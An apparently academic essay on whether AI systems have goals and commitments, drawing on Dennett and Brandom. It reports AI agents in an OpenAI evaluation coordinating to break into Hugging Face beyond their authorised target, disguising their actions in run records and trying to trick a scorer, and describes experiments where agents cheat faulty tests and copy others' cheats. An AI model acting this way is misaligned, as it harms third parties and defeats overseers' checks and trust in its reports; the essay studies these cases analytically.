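But the fact that we have predicted a system's behaviour by attributing a goal to it doesn't explain why we should be able to keep doing so. The mouse in the corridor may have learned to go right because the cheese was always there. If so, "it wants the cheese" correctly predicts everything the mouse does in training, but fails once someone moves the cheese. An argument that an AI system will do something harmful that it has never done before faces the same difficulty, because the intentional stance alone doesn't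 determine which of the goals that fit the system's past behaviour will also fit its future behaviour. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) derives limits on how well anyone can predict an agent in a new environment from its behaviour alone, even assuming that an internal model of the world guides the agent.

Researchers who take the intentional stance therefore also need experiments that change the system's environment, evidence about its internals, and knowledge of its training. This is a reason to improve how they attribute goals rather than stop attributing them. A researcher who finds a plan to disable monitoring in a system's internal activity still has to describe it as a plan, and she will want to know what she can predict from it.

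### A gate the mouse may not use

None of these measures refers to commitments. McGregor and colleagues call their attributions "normative-epistemic", but the norms are those of rational choice, which determine what the mouse should do if it wants the cheese. They don't give the mouse obligations to anyone. When a mouse fails to reach the cheese, its score goes down, but the failure doesn't entitle anyone to complain.

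The block-stacking score is closer to Brandom's concerns because it compares what a model did with what it could have done on a task that someone gave it. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take several measurements, then built poor towers without taking them. Everitt and colleagues treat this as an example of low goal-directedness. A user could describe it as the model failing to do what it had recognised a reason to do. Whether the remark really acknowledged a reason depends on whether a language model can undertake commitments at all, which the score does not test.

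The measures also leave out what a system is permitted to do. Suppose the mouse can reach the cheese by a long path or through a gate that mice may not use. If the only goal considered is getting the cheese, both routes count as success. Researchers can include the rule by counting a trip through the gate against the mouse, but the measure doesn't supply the rule. Everitt and colleagues give the human example of making money, which is good unless done by fraud. For the AI system that writes programs, the equivalent is editing the automatic check so that it accepts everything. To call this misconduct, an engineer needs to know what the system was allowed to do as well as what it was trying to do.

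Safety work therefore needs norms, but these can come from the people who use the system. A mouse that goes through the gate breaks their rule even if it doesn't understand what a rule is. An engineer can lock the gate, predict which mice will try it and limit the damage without deciding whether a mouse has undertaken any commitment. If safety research had to settle that question first, it would ignore systems that could do harm but couldn't undertake commitments.

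It matters whether a system responds to the rule itself or only to the penalty for breaking it. Suppose two AI systems never edit the check while someone is watching. One avoids it because its makers would notice and retrain it, and the other because they have forbidden it. The engineer can tell them apart by convincing both that nobody will look. Rajcic and Søgaard recommend studying sensitivity to norms in a similar way, by simulating groups of agents and watching how they behave under different constraints. Dennett could say that the second system wants to follow the rule. Brandom would also ask whether it could defend what it did when challenged and object when another system broke the rule.

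Such questions might improve predictions too. *Behavioral Inference at Scale* (2025) reports inferring agents' motives from their behaviour almost perfectly in a navigation task, but identifying their belief systems less than half the time. It proposes asking agents to explain and justify their choices. An engineer can use the answers as further behavioural evidence for her predictions, and discount them if the system has a reason to lie. But if she releases a program because the system told her it had tested the code, she is relying on its word, and no measure of goal-directedness shows whether she is entitled to.

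## The Hugging Face break-in of July 2026: finding the motive of AI agents

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of tens of thousands of AI agents, each of which was supposed to work alone. About 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of those then attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI had not asked for this, and many of the agents wrote in their reasoning that it was outside their task.

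The Decoder reported OpenAI's early account, in which the agents broke into Hugging Face to steal solutions to the test. OpenAI and two independent research firms published fuller accounts on 26 August (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). One was METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two staff from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and a researcher from Redwood Research worked at OpenAI for six days. They concluded that the agents mainly wanted to find out how an automatic scorer would grade them.

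The investigators used the intentional stance, though to explain what the agents had already done rather than to predict what they would do next. They considered several goals the agents might have had and asked which best fitted the evidence.

### Answers they already had

Each agent received a program with a known flaw and had to use that flaw to retrieve a hidden piece of data, called the flag. Under the instructions, an agent would fail if it got the flag any other way. The test's makers did not intend it, but in an estimated 30 to 40% of the tasks the flaw could not be used to get the flag, so an agent given one of these tasks had no way to pass within the rules.

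Within hours of starting to exchange messages, the agents had worked out how to produce the flag for any task. The main attack on Hugging Face came more than two days later. An agent that wanted only the right answer could have submitted it and stopped.

The agents held back because they believed the scorer would also read the record of each run and fail any agent that had got its flag in the wrong way. They had concluded this from a paper describing the test. But OpenAI had not set up this check, and METR says the agents could have got a perfect score by submitting the flags they had.

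Under Dennett's method, we attribute true beliefs to a system unless there is a special explanation for a false one. The paper provides that explanation here. Someone who assumed that the agents knew how OpenAI scored them would find the break-in baffling, and might conclude that they wanted access to Hugging Face for its own sake. If we instead attribute to them a false belief about the scoring, their desire to pass the test explains most of what they did.

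| Possible goal | What we would expect | What METR found |
|---|---|---|
| Getting the answers | The agents stop once they can produce the flags | They could produce them more than two days before the main attack |
| Learning how the scorer works | They look for the scorer's code and for records of earlier runs | Nearly all the agents sampled gave this as a reason |
| Helping other agents | They take risks that could benefit only the others | Some did, though often after deciding that they could not pass themselves |
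| Hiding from people | They plan around human reviewers | They often planned around automatic checks, but very rarely around people |

Learning about the scorer was a means of passing, so the evidence also bears on whether the agents wanted to pass or to do the task they had been set. The engineer has the same question about the system that rewrites programs. The impossible tasks help answer this, because an agent that cared only about doing the task as set would have reported that it couldn't be done. These agents looked for ways to trick the scorer instead. But in the first hours most of their messages were about finding valid solutions, so they may have preferred an honest pass when they thought they could get one.

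### What the agents wrote

The investigators also had about 1,300 records of runs, which included the agents' chains of thought (the reasoning a model writes out before it acts), and more than 70,000 messages and files. They took 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour and had an AI model list the reasons each one gave.

| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
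| Solutions, or records of other agents' runs | 89 |
| Wider access to shared systems or passwords | 66 |
| Exploring whatever turned up | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the program they had to attack | 25 |
| Helping the other agents | 21 |

That is nearly four reasons per agent, and at least 86 agents must have mentioned both the scorer and the solutions or records. These counts can't show which reason mattered more. The AI model also labelled each agent with a main motive, which was the scorer for about 60% and solutions or records for about 30%. METR warns that the two were often hard to separate, since an agent might want the record of an earlier run for what it revealed about scoring. The investigators did not have time to check the labels carefully.

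Random labelling mistakes would probably make the difference look smaller than it really was. The mistakes would have to favour the scorer to make it look like the main motive when it wasn't. If 15 of the 60 agents were really after solutions or records, the two groups would be equal. Such a bias is possible because GPT-5.6 Sol, which did the labelling, often adopted the point of view of the agents it was reading about, and METR worried that its summaries were too charitable. About 5% of the agents in the attack also ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. The fact that the agents could already produce the answers is stronger evidence because it depends much less on these labels.

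The agents' reasoning is probably better evidence than a statement they wrote for someone else to read. They worked hard to falsify the records of their actions, but the investigators found no sign that they tried to falsify their reasoning, even though a scorer with the full record could have read the reasoning too.

Many agents had no clear plan. One agent, which became a leading coordinator of the attack, wrote that other agents' logs might contain "novel exploration" even if those agents had all failed. Attributing a vague goal to such an agent, such as "find anything that might help us pass", may predict its behaviour better than attributing a more precise one.

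METR says only that the attack "seemed primarily motivated" by an interest in the scorer. About 95% of the agents ran on a research model that OpenAI had since deactivated, so the investigators could not question it or test it again. With access to it, they could have tested this motive by truthfully telling some agents that no scorer would read the records of their runs. If METR is right, most of those agents would have submitted their flags and left Hugging Face alone. OpenAI would then have avoided the attack but received scores that did not measure the agents' skill.

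The investigation also did not cover how training produced the motive. According to The Decoder, METR wants companies to log such incidents and investigate the most serious ones, including how the "motives" behind them arose from training and deployment.

### Washoe's water bird

A year before the break-in, *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau et al., 2025) criticised how researchers attribute motives to AI systems. The paper discusses research on "scheming", which means covertly and strategically pursuing goals that conflict with what people want. It compares this research with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach language to apes.

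Washoe, a chimpanzee, learned 132 signs, and when she first saw a swan she signed "water bird". The researchers were impressed, but they had not worked out how often apt combinations would occur by chance. The psychologist Herb Terrace later recorded every session with another chimpanzee, Nim, and found that the trainers were prompting him without realising it. Nim's most famous "sentence" was 16 signs long and asked for an orange. He may just have learned to keep signing until he got what he wanted.

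Summerfield and colleagues find similar faults in research on scheming. They say it relies too much on striking examples, often lacks control conditions, has no clear theory of what would count as scheming, and uses words such as "pretend" and "know" too freely. In one study, an AI model tried to rewrite the board in 74% of its chess games, which Summerfield and colleagues accept as evidence of hacking. But the study also counted unexpected moves as hacking, and those may just have been bad moves. In another study, models gave wrong answers when researchers told them to, which may show only that the models follow instructions.

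They suggest testing whether a model's behaviour seems sinister because of the menacing story around it. A model told both to finish its task at all costs and to shut itself down may sometimes avoid shutting down. Researchers could give a model equally contradictory instructions about which dessert to recommend. If it wavered just as much, its behaviour in the shutdown test would seem much less sinister.

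They also warn about the intentional stance, meaning people's tendency to attribute beliefs and desires to anything that behaves a little like a person. But Dennett's stance is a method for making predictions, and its attributions can fail. If Nim was making sentences, his signs should have had some grammatical structure. Terrace checked and found none. His work is a good reason to distrust impressive anecdotes, but it also shows how to test an attribution and reject it.

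The break-in avoids some of these criticisms. Nobody invented a story to tempt the agents into attacking Hugging Face, and the attack was real. METR checked 10 to 30 records to see whether any agent had decided the attack was an intended part of its task, and found none that had. But the investigation had no control condition, and AI models selected most of the passages the investigators read.

It is also consistent with a more ordinary explanation, that the agents were following suggestions in the messages they saw. More than 90% of the agents already active on the message board soon joined the attack. A quarter of those sampled mentioned an assignment from another agent, and one researcher told the investigators that the agents had been trained to collaborate in certain cases.

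A readiness to go along with other agents may explain why so many joined, but it cannot explain what the earliest agents did, because they had no messages to follow. It also doesn't fit the agents that put their own tasks first. One agent had set up a way to send the others information about the scorer after its run ended, but removed it minutes before submitting because leaving it in place might have ruined the agent's own result. The most plausible account combines this readiness with a desire to pass. Researchers could test it by having other agents urge an agent to do something that would not help anyone pass.

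Summerfield and colleagues also doubt that written reasoning reliably reveals how a model reached its answer. In one experiment, models often changed their answers after a hint, but mentioned relying on it in only 20 to 30% of cases. The agents' reasoning may likewise have left out some of their motives, which is another reason to give more weight to what they did when they already had the answers.

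### Wanting and quasi-wanting

Philosophers disagree about whether the agents really wanted to know how they would be scored, even if describing them that way best predicts their behavior. Interpretationism, the view that to have beliefs and desires is to be best interpreted as having them, implies that in that case they did.

Simon Goldstein and Benjamin Levinstein discussed this view in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024). They argued that language models represent the world internally, but left open whether the models' dispositions to act were stable enough to count as beliefs and desires. Goldstein and Harvey Lederman then applied interpretationism to ChatGPT in *What Does ChatGPT Want?* (2025). The agents of 2026 give an interpreter much more behavior to interpret than a chatbot's replies do, since some of them worked on a single problem for days.

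One objection is that a language model only produces words that are likely to come next. List (2025), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, cites Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann's reply that even if training rewards only good text prediction, having beliefs may help a model predict well, just as accurate beliefs help people win board games or invest money. We also can't predict whether an agent will attack Hugging Face just from knowing that it produces likely words.

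List keeps Dennett's test but treats passing it as evidence of agency, not as what agency is. He compares agency with gravity, which we have reason to believe in because it explains so much. On his view, METR's findings support the claim that the agents really had this goal, but other evidence could still count against it. Block's machine, which looks up every reply, would then provide good but misleading evidence of a mind.

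The philosopher David Chalmers (2025) offers more neutral terms, "quasi-beliefs" and "quasi-desires". A system has a quasi-desire if we can interpret its behaviour as expressing a desire, whether or not it has a real one. Someone who thinks only conscious beings can want anything could therefore agree that the agents quasi-wanted information about the scorer. The terms let people who disagree about minds discuss the same evidence. They may also make a goal sound less serious than it is, because an agent with a quasi-desire to break into a company can do as much damage as one with a real desire.

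In *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026) also separate "as-if" descriptions of a system's goals from stronger claims about intentionality. They suggest the term "agentic tool" for a system that acts with some independence but whose objectives and constraints still come from human design and use. The term fits these agents awkwardly, because they spent days trying to get around the constraints people had given them.

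### Who had the goal?

"The agents wanted to know how they would be scored" could be about at least three things. It could be about the network, the trained model that thousands of agents can run on at once. It could be about a character the network plays, such as a determined hacker. Or it could be about one run, in which the network works on a particular task with instructions, tools and a record of events specific to that run.

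Runs of GPT-5.6 Sol behaved differently from one another, which is a reason not to attribute the goal to the network. Some runs took part in the attack, while others later analysed it for METR. The investigators noticed no case of these later runs misleading them, though they could not rule it out. If the network wanted to know how to trick the scorer, it is hard to explain why only some of its runs tried to find out. It seems more accurate to say that the network tends to develop this goal in certain circumstances.

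Summerfield and colleagues favour something like the view that the system is playing a character. When an actor plays a gangster who betrays his friends, we learn little about what the actor wants or how he will behave off stage. This comparison works well for tests built around a fictional scenario. It is less reassuring about the break-in, because an actor who robs a real bank while playing a robber has still committed a robbery, and we would want to know which other roles might lead him to do the same.

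List attributes free will to the whole system, not to the computer it runs on, just as we say that a person makes a choice, not her brain. By the same reasoning, the goal of learning about the scorer would belong to a run, since a run includes the instructions and the record as well as the network. But it can be unclear where a run begins and ends. After a technical reset, one agent found messages it did not remember sending. Another agent took over the work of the agent that had started the message board, and thought of that agent as its predecessor.

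The choice affects how we describe agents that gave up their own chances of passing. One agent with plenty of time left agreed to end its run early so that the others could learn something about the scorer. If the goal of passing belonged to that run, the agent sacrificed itself for the others, but if the goal belonged to the network, ending the run was more like a chess player giving up a pawn.

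These descriptions also make different predictions. A network pursuing its own goal should help only copies of itself, whereas an agent that wants to help its peers might also help agents running on other models. Agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol shared a message board with agents running on the research model, which slightly favours the second description. But the agents may not have known which model they were writing to.

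For practical purposes, nobody has to choose just one answer.

| Where the goal might lie | What we would expect | A suitable precaution |
|---|---|---|
| One run | It ends when the run ends | Stop the run |
| A character | It returns when something prompts the same role | Change the instructions or training that produce the role |
| The network | New runs develop it in similar circumstances | Retrain or withdraw the model |
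| The group of agents | It survives the loss of individual agents | Cut off communication and delete the messages |

The last row adds the group because the agents' messages remained after many of the agents that wrote them had stopped running. Most of the leading agents stopped on 12 July, but others later rediscovered the message board and began using methods the earlier ones had left there.

### A rule the agents knew about

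On Brandom's account, none of this shows that the agents had goals in the full sense, because an agent can be predictable without having undertaken any commitment. But his account does draw attention to the fact that they were not allowed to break in, which an explanation of their motives leaves out.

One agent wrote that the user "only authorizes target server". Breaking into Hugging Face therefore broke this rule, whether an agent did it to learn about the scorer, to find answers or because another agent had asked. Whether the agents broke a rule is a separate question from why they did it, and answering one doesn't answer the other. Neither answer settles who is legally responsible, a question that belongs in the discussion of the airline chatbot.

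Knowing the rule rarely stopped the agents. One noted that the attack was outside the intended scope, but decided to continue because its task was impossible and its peers were doing it. Another recognised the attack as malicious and stayed out of it. METR found only three to six cases in which an agent considered alerting a person or reporting the activity outside the group, and none of those agents did so. For someone trying to predict the agents' behaviour, this is evidence that the rule had little influence. If the agents could undertake commitments, Brandom could also say that they had recognised a reason against the attack and owed someone an explanation for ignoring it.

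The agents fare worse on Haugeland's account. An agent committed to the standards of the test would say that the task has to change when it finds the task impossible, but most of these agents tried to make their failure look like success.

### If the goals were not real

If a philosopher convinced OpenAI that its agents had no real goals, the company would have little reason to change its precautions. Those depend on what the agents are likely to do, which is the same whether we call their goals real, quasi or as-if. OpenAI should still expect an agent with an impossible task to look for ways around the scorer. It should also keep its agents apart, remove impossible tasks where it can, and give agents an easy way to report any that remain.

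Which goal the agents have matters much more. If they want answers, a company can protect the answers. If they want to know how they will be scored, the company also has to protect the scorer, or consider telling them how it works. If they want to deceive people, investigators need evidence that the agents cannot alter. METR found little sign that the agents wanted to deceive people, but about 7% of the records it examined contained actions that agents had disguised, mostly in small tests. These agents were preparing to fool an automatic scorer, and the same methods could have fooled the investigators.

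It would be dangerous if engineers denied that the goals are real and therefore stopped asking what their agents were trying to do. Another risk is that people who insist the goals are real may assume that the agents also share the rest of human psychology. For example, we usually conclude that a person who gives up her own chances to help a group is loyal or brave, but some of the agents that did so had already worked out that they had almost nothing to lose.

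## A language model asked to stand by its answer: commitments between people and machines

The investigators could not question the model behind most of the Hugging Face agents, but people can challenge a model that is still running. *From Reasons to Reason-Shaped Prose* (Muhammad, 2026) describes one such challenge from November 2025, in which Muhammad asked Claude Sonnet, an Anthropic language model, whether governments should ban AI boyfriends and girlfriends. Muhammad then interpreted the answer as a set of commitments in Brandom's sense and challenged the model on them twice.

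### Three prompts about AI companions

The model's first answer contained four main claims:

- Adults should generally be free to choose their own relationships and technologies.
- AI companions can give real comfort to people who are isolated or socially anxious.
- They also carry risks, such as dependency, social withdrawal and loss of privacy.
- A ban would be disproportionate, so governments should regulate AI companions instead, for example with age limits and data protection.

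The claim about comfort helps support the claim about bans, so if the model lost its entitlement to the first, it would have to reconsider the second.

The second prompt asked the model to think again using the terms "emotional dependency", "manipulative targeting" and "commodification of intimacy". It replied that these were serious concerns and called for stronger regulation, but it still opposed a ban because governments regulate social media, gaming and dating apps without banning them. Muhammad objects that if companies deliberately exploit lonely people, those people are choosing less freely. The model should therefore have revised its claim about freedom, or explained why the comparison with social media still held.

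The third prompt stipulated that long-term studies had found that AI companions increase social withdrawal and worsen mental health. The model replied that this would contradict what it had said about comfort, and that a ban would be easier to defend if the harm were severe and widespread. But it never said its earlier claim was false. Muhammad concludes that the model described a revision without making one, and that explanations like these are tools people can use in their own reasoning, "not yet unambiguous participants in it".

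The model's replies were better than this suggests. A stipulated finding is only a supposition. If Ben says "Suppose the film ends at six", Anna can answer "Then I'd miss the train" without returning her ticket. The model's conditional answer also committed it to something. If it later accepted that the harm was severe and widespread but saw no stronger case for a ban, a user could object. A stronger word also doesn't always require a new conclusion. Someone can think that casinos exploit gamblers and still prefer regulating casinos to banning them. Muhammad has a better case that the model owed an explanation of its comparison.

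One exchange shows very little. The same prompts might produce a plain retraction on another day, newer models might respond differently, and Muhammad did not ask any people the same questions for comparison. Muhammad considers the objection that many people would hedge in the same way, and replies that we can remind a person next week of what she said and hold her to it, whereas readers mostly supply the continuity between the model's answers themselves. This may be true, but Muhammad could have said the same if the model had written "I was wrong about comfort". The conclusion therefore rests more on a general view of what language models are than on the transcript.

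### Matching a rule and following it

That view has several defenders among philosophers who draw on Brandom. The article "LLMs and the Logical Space of Reasons" argues that language models conform to the rules of reasoning without following them. Sambrotta (2026), in *Commentary on "LLMs and the Logical Space of Reasons"*, reports and extends this argument. A model learns which words tend to follow which others, so its sentences fit the patterns that rules produce in human writing, but the model does not treat those rules as binding. Sambrotta concludes that a model's statements are "degenerate speech acts", which have the form of assertions although nobody undertakes the commitment that an assertion normally carries.

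Sambrotta considers two more generous descriptions. A model might speak on somebody's behalf, as a spokesman does, but in most conversations with a chatbot it is hard to say whose claims it would be making. Or it might be like a small child who has begun to grasp what follows from what. He rejects this comparison too, because he thinks that models respond to statistics about words and that this differs from an incomplete grasp of reasons.

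The argument uses Brandom's point that a regularity is not a norm. This shows that regular behaviour is not enough for following a rule, but not that something that learned from regularities cannot follow one. Children learn language partly by picking up patterns in what they hear, and a description of how their brains do this wouldn't mention commitments either.

It has also become harder to say what a model fails to grasp. Kublikowski (2025), in *What Is Distinctive About Human Intelligence in the Context of Artificial Intelligence?*, uses Brandom's example of the parrot that says "red" without knowing what follows from it. He adds that someone who understands "friend" knows that a friend is honest, faithful and caring. Language models draw such inferences easily, so the parrot example doesn't fit them. For Kublikowski, the fundamental difference between people and language models is that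 people are aware of their own reasoning. That may be a real difference, but Brandom separates using concepts from being able to feel, so showing that commitments require consciousness takes a further argument. Sambrotta mentions a 2026 article by Simonelli among recent proposals that a system might use concepts without feeling anything.

Brandom's example of the drunken recruit raises another difficulty for the argument. The recruit enlisted by taking the shilling, whatever he was thinking. If commitments work like this, describing what happens inside a model isn't enough to show that it has none. We have to ask what people are entitled to do when it fails to keep its word.

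### Who keeps the score?

In *Asymmetric Communication*, Fenoglio (2026) argues that people do all the scorekeeping when they talk to a language model. Suppose a model tells a tourist that a museum opens at nine. On Fenoglio's account, the message prompts the tourist to keep score. She decides whether it is correct, and if she finds the doors locked at nine, she and the people who provided the model bear the consequences. If she never reads the message, it has no standing in any conversation.

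Fenoglio says this would remain true however capable models became. Having a commitment means holding a position among people who can challenge and sanction one another, and no behavioural test can establish that a system holds it. He leaves open whether future institutions could give AI systems such a position, but denies that a machine could gain it by its own efforts.

Fenoglio is right that behaviour alone does not confer a status. This is true of people too, since adults credit children with commitments before the children can defend them. If a community gives the status, we need to know when giving it makes sense. A child who scolds her doll gives it the status too, but this makes no sense because the doll cannot do anything with it. A system's behaviour can therefore still show whether it is a reasonable candidate for the status.

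Fenoglio's claim that only people assess what anyone says also looks too strong. A model can tell a user that her new request conflicts with an earlier one. Fenoglio could answer that the model's objection counts only if the user takes it up. But a football referee's whistle counts only because a league appointed him, and he still judges the foul. The more important difference between the referee and the model is that the league can hold the referee responsible for a bad decision.

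### Respect and loss

According to Fenoglio, a language model has no stake in a conversation. Almotahari (2025) uses a similar idea in *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI* to argue that today's models cannot make assertions. He presents part of this argument as his version of Haugeland's remark that computers don't give a damn.

Almotahari uses "assertion" to mean passing on knowledge by giving one's word. In the central cases, a speaker who asserts something respects the listener, meaning that she gives the listener's goals proper weight when deciding what to say. If two people are cooperating and one shows the other this respect, the other owes it in return, because he would otherwise be taking advantage of her. Almotahari holds that we owe language models no such respect. It follows that they do not have it for us, so they are not cooperative speakers and cannot give their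 word. They may still pass on knowledge, perhaps as a clock does.

Someone who thinks that a model does give weight to a user's goals can reverse the argument and conclude that we owe the model something. Almotahari's conclusion therefore depends on a moral judgement about what people owe to machines, and those who disagree about models may disagree about that judgement too. One could also deny that giving weight to someone's goals earns the respect due to a partner in conversation. A guide dog adjusts what it does to its owner's goals, but the owner hardly seems to owe it that kind of respect, whatever else they owe it.

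Brandom's account may not require that a speaker care about being penalized. The recruit faced a court martial whether or not he minded, and a villager barred from the festival has lost a right even if he hates festivals. An AI system can lose a similar status without suffering. Suppose it reports to an engineer that it has tested a program, and she discovers that it hasn't. She may stop accepting its reports about tests and demand the log every time. Its reports would then no longer entitle her to release a program.

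For this to work as it does between people, the system has to keep track of the change. It should now offer logs instead of its word. A model can do that while the engineer's complaint is in the text it is working from. If she opens a new conversation the next morning, it may again assure her that everything has passed.

### Paris, Texas

Some work that starts from Brandom makes room for language models. *Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?* (Arai and Tsugawa 2024) proposes that his theory of meaning describes these models better than its rivals do. Many theories explain meaning by a relation between words and things, but a model trained only on text is given only words. If developers replaced every "apples are red" in its training text with "apples are rainbow-coloured", it would probably describe apples that way. It learns about a word from how people use it with other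 words and what they go on to say, and Brandom explains meaning in roughly those terms.

Arai and Tsugawa compare Brandom's theory with the workings of a language model called BERT. In "That pig is grunting, so it must be happy", BERT links "it" strongly to "that" and "pig". Brandom also explains words like "it" through their links to earlier words, without starting from a connection to an animal. Arai and Tsugawa acknowledge that the comparison is limited, because Brandom builds his theory from whole claims, whereas a model calculates with long lists of numbers. They leave open whether models really use concepts. Their case is therefore better as an account of what a model's sentences mean than as evidence that the model is bound by them.

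Suppose a user asks what Paris is known for, and the model mentions the Eiffel Tower. When she says she meant Paris, Texas, the model apologises and describes the Texan town. Leighton, in *Do LLMs Speak?*, counts this as taking part in language, because the model took up a remark, repaired a misunderstanding and helped her find out what she wanted to know. Some philosophers would also require an intention to be understood, or a causal link to the town. Leighton thinks we should add such requirements only when they help to explain something, so whether a model "speaks" depends partly on the theory and on our reasons for asking.

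Leighton calls a language model norm-sensitive, because it adjusts when someone points out a mistake, but not norm-responsible, because it does not recognise its claims as commitments that bind it. For example, a model that calls Sydney the capital of Australia may apologise when a user corrects it, then give the same answer when she asks again in a new conversation. Leighton thinks this shows that the model did not really revise its claim.

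The restart is weaker evidence than it seems. As with the Hugging Face agents, it matters whether we are talking about the network or about one run of it. The new run had not answered "Sydney" or received the correction. If Anna corrects herself and her sister then makes the same mistake, Anna has not gone back on anything. The test shows that the network carries no commitment from one conversation to the next, but not that a run has none while it lasts.

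A commitment has to outlast the conversation in which it was made, since Ben needs to be able to complain on Saturday about what Anna promised for Friday. Some AI systems now keep records between sessions, but Leighton says that they only use the stored text as more material for their next answer. He thinks a system would instead have to recognise its earlier reasoning as its own, treat it as limiting what it may say next, and resolve any conflict by defending, revising or retracting something. He also says that sensitivity and responsibility differ in kind, so better training will not remove the distinction. But even if the distinction is permanent, a particular system could still move from sensitivity to responsibility, and an experimenter could look for his three conditions.

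### Reward as a sanction

Arai and Tsugawa also suggest that language models already live under sanctions, because developers train them on human ratings. In the usual method, people compare two answers to the same prompt and choose the better one. The developers then train a second network, called the reward model, to give the preferred answer a higher score. For each pair, training reduces the quantity

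loss = −ln σ(score of preferred answer − score of other answer)

where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ). If the reward model scores the preferred answer one point higher than the other, the loss is about 0.31. If it scores it one point lower, the loss is about 1.31, so training pushes the scores towards the order the raters chose.

The developers next adjust the language model to maximise its average score minus a penalty, weighted by β, for moving away from its original behaviour. Suppose the model originally gave each of two answers half the time, their scores differ by one point, and β is 0.5. The best balance between score and penalty makes the higher-scoring answer e², or about 7.4, times as likely as the other, so the probability of the lower-scoring answer falls from 50% to about 12%.

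This fits the simplest definition of a sanction that Brandom considers, a response that makes the behaviour it follows less likely. He thinks this definition leaves out the difference between what someone does and what she ought to do. Suppose the raters prefer a confident wrong answer about a medicine to a hesitant right one. Training will make the wrong answer more likely. If the reward settled what was correct, the wrong answer would have become correct, and nobody could say that the raters had made a mistake. We can say so because the raters were supposed to choose the true answer, and that norm comes from their practice.

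Arai and Tsugawa reply by distinguishing two points of view, following Sapalski's work on Brandom. People inside a practice see a norm where an outsider sees only a pattern of behaviour, so a norm can exist even though physics describes everything that happens. That may be right about people, but it helps with language models only if they are among the insiders, which is the point in dispute.

Reward training also resembles the beating at the hut more than the ban from the festival, because it changes what the model is likely to say without changing what it is permitted to say. Developers can impose something closer to a ban, for instance by no longer letting a system publish code without a person's approval. That changes the system's permissions and can leave the model's weights unchanged.

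Gubelmann argued in 2024 that training on feedback brings language models into some of the practices that give words their meaning. *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models* (2025) replies that a model does not understand the reward as a reason and can't consider whether to accept it. That is a fair description of the training itself, which adjusts the model automatically. But a toddler can't dispute her first corrections either, and what she learns from them lets her dispute later ones. Whether a model can judge corrections during training therefore matters less than whether, once trained, it can tell a deserved correction from an undeserved one.

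Models also sanction other models. In some training, one model rates another's answers without any person taking part. The rater treats answers as better or worse, so it has the same role as the villagers with the sticks. However, if both models drifted towards the same mistake, nothing in their exchange would count as noticing it.

### A faulty test and 20,000 agents

Groups of AI agents provide better evidence on whether models hold one another to commitments. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents running on six commercial models. Vaid preregistered the design and predictions of each experiment. The agents' task was much like that of the AI system that rewrites programs.

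Each agent received a programming problem in which one of the tests expected a wrong answer, so every correct program failed. Agents were told not to tailor their programs to the tests and to report any task that could not be done. Of the agents working alone, 7% cheated by making their programs pass the faulty test anyway. Others worked in teams and could open a record of the programs their teammates had submitted, each marked "accepted" or "rejected" by an automatic check. Of the agents who saw an accepted cheating program in the record, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work.

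Part of the difference in cheating between agents in teams and agents working alone arose because the team instructions said that a program would be accepted if it passed the visible tests. When Vaid gave agents working alone the same instruction, 30 out of 68 cheated. With this instruction kept in place for a fairer comparison, adding one accepted cheat to the record raised cheating from 44% to 96% for GPT-5.6 Luna, the model used in most of the experiments, and from 9% to 86% for GPT-4.1. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it could see an accepted cheat.

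Rejecting cheats only partly prevented further cheating. Most agents still copied a cheat marked "rejected". In another experiment, an AI reviewer read the programs and approved only one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who saw the results cheated.

| What Vaid added | Model | Cheated without it | Cheated with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalised the cheat's author | GPT-5.6 Luna | 96% | 68% |
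| A note admitting that the test was faulty | GPT-4.1 | 86% | 44% |
| A message in which the cheater recommended the cheat | GPT-5.6 Luna | 64% | 63% |
| A warning from an honest teammate, with the cheat unmarked | GPT-5.6 Luna | 64% | 21% |

Vaid attributes much of this to descriptive norms, social psychologists' term for what people see others in their group doing. On his account, agents learn from an accepted cheat what the group tolerates. He also considers a simpler explanation, that they learn a method that works from the record.

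He does not ask whether the agents had norms in Brandom's sense, and the results can be read as evidence that they did not. A descriptive norm is a regularity in behaviour. If the group's behaviour determined what was correct, cheating would have become correct once 94% of the agents did it, but they were still breaking a rule in their instructions.

Imitation explains some of the cheating. A working cheat with no author's name on it raised cheating among lone agents from 4 in 60 to 12 in 60. But imitation does not explain why the same program had more influence when it was marked "accepted", or why cheating rose from zero to 14% among agents who had seen six honest teammates fail, since those agents had no cheat to imitate.

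The agents may instead have been learning what the check would accept, much as the Hugging Face agents tried to learn how a scorer would grade them. This fits the effects of the sentence about acceptance and the honest failures, but it fits the effect of the note about the faulty test less well. The note halved GPT-4.1's cheating without changing which programs would be accepted. The honest warning did not change which programs would be accepted either, and it mostly repeated a rule every agent already had. The agents seem to have responded to something besides their chance of success. They may have taken the warning as a reason, or it may only have made the rule harder to overlook.

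The experiments do not show agents holding one another to the rule. Vaid planted the teammates who gave warnings. The AI reviewer treated cheats as incorrect, but its rejections only partly restrained the agents who saw them. Vaid also cites a 2026 case study by Paglieri and colleagues in which agents reported a cheat to their group but could not stop it. That is closer to what happens at the hut, because those agents were clearly doing more than copying the cheat.

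Fenoglio thinks conventions that arise between models become norms only when people take them up, so he would not count even a successful protest as a norm among machines. But Brandom's villagers did not need outsiders to approve their rule about leaves. If a group of agents barred cheats from its shared record, and a barred agent stayed away even though it could still write there, it would be hard to deny that the group had a norm just because no person was involved.

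The influence of a cheat, like that of an apology, mostly disappeared when a new agent took over. After seeing an accepted cheat, 70% of agents cheated on a second problem in the same conversation, compared with 32% of those that had seen an empty record. When a new agent worked only from the earlier agent's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%.

### Telling a scorekeeper from a mimic

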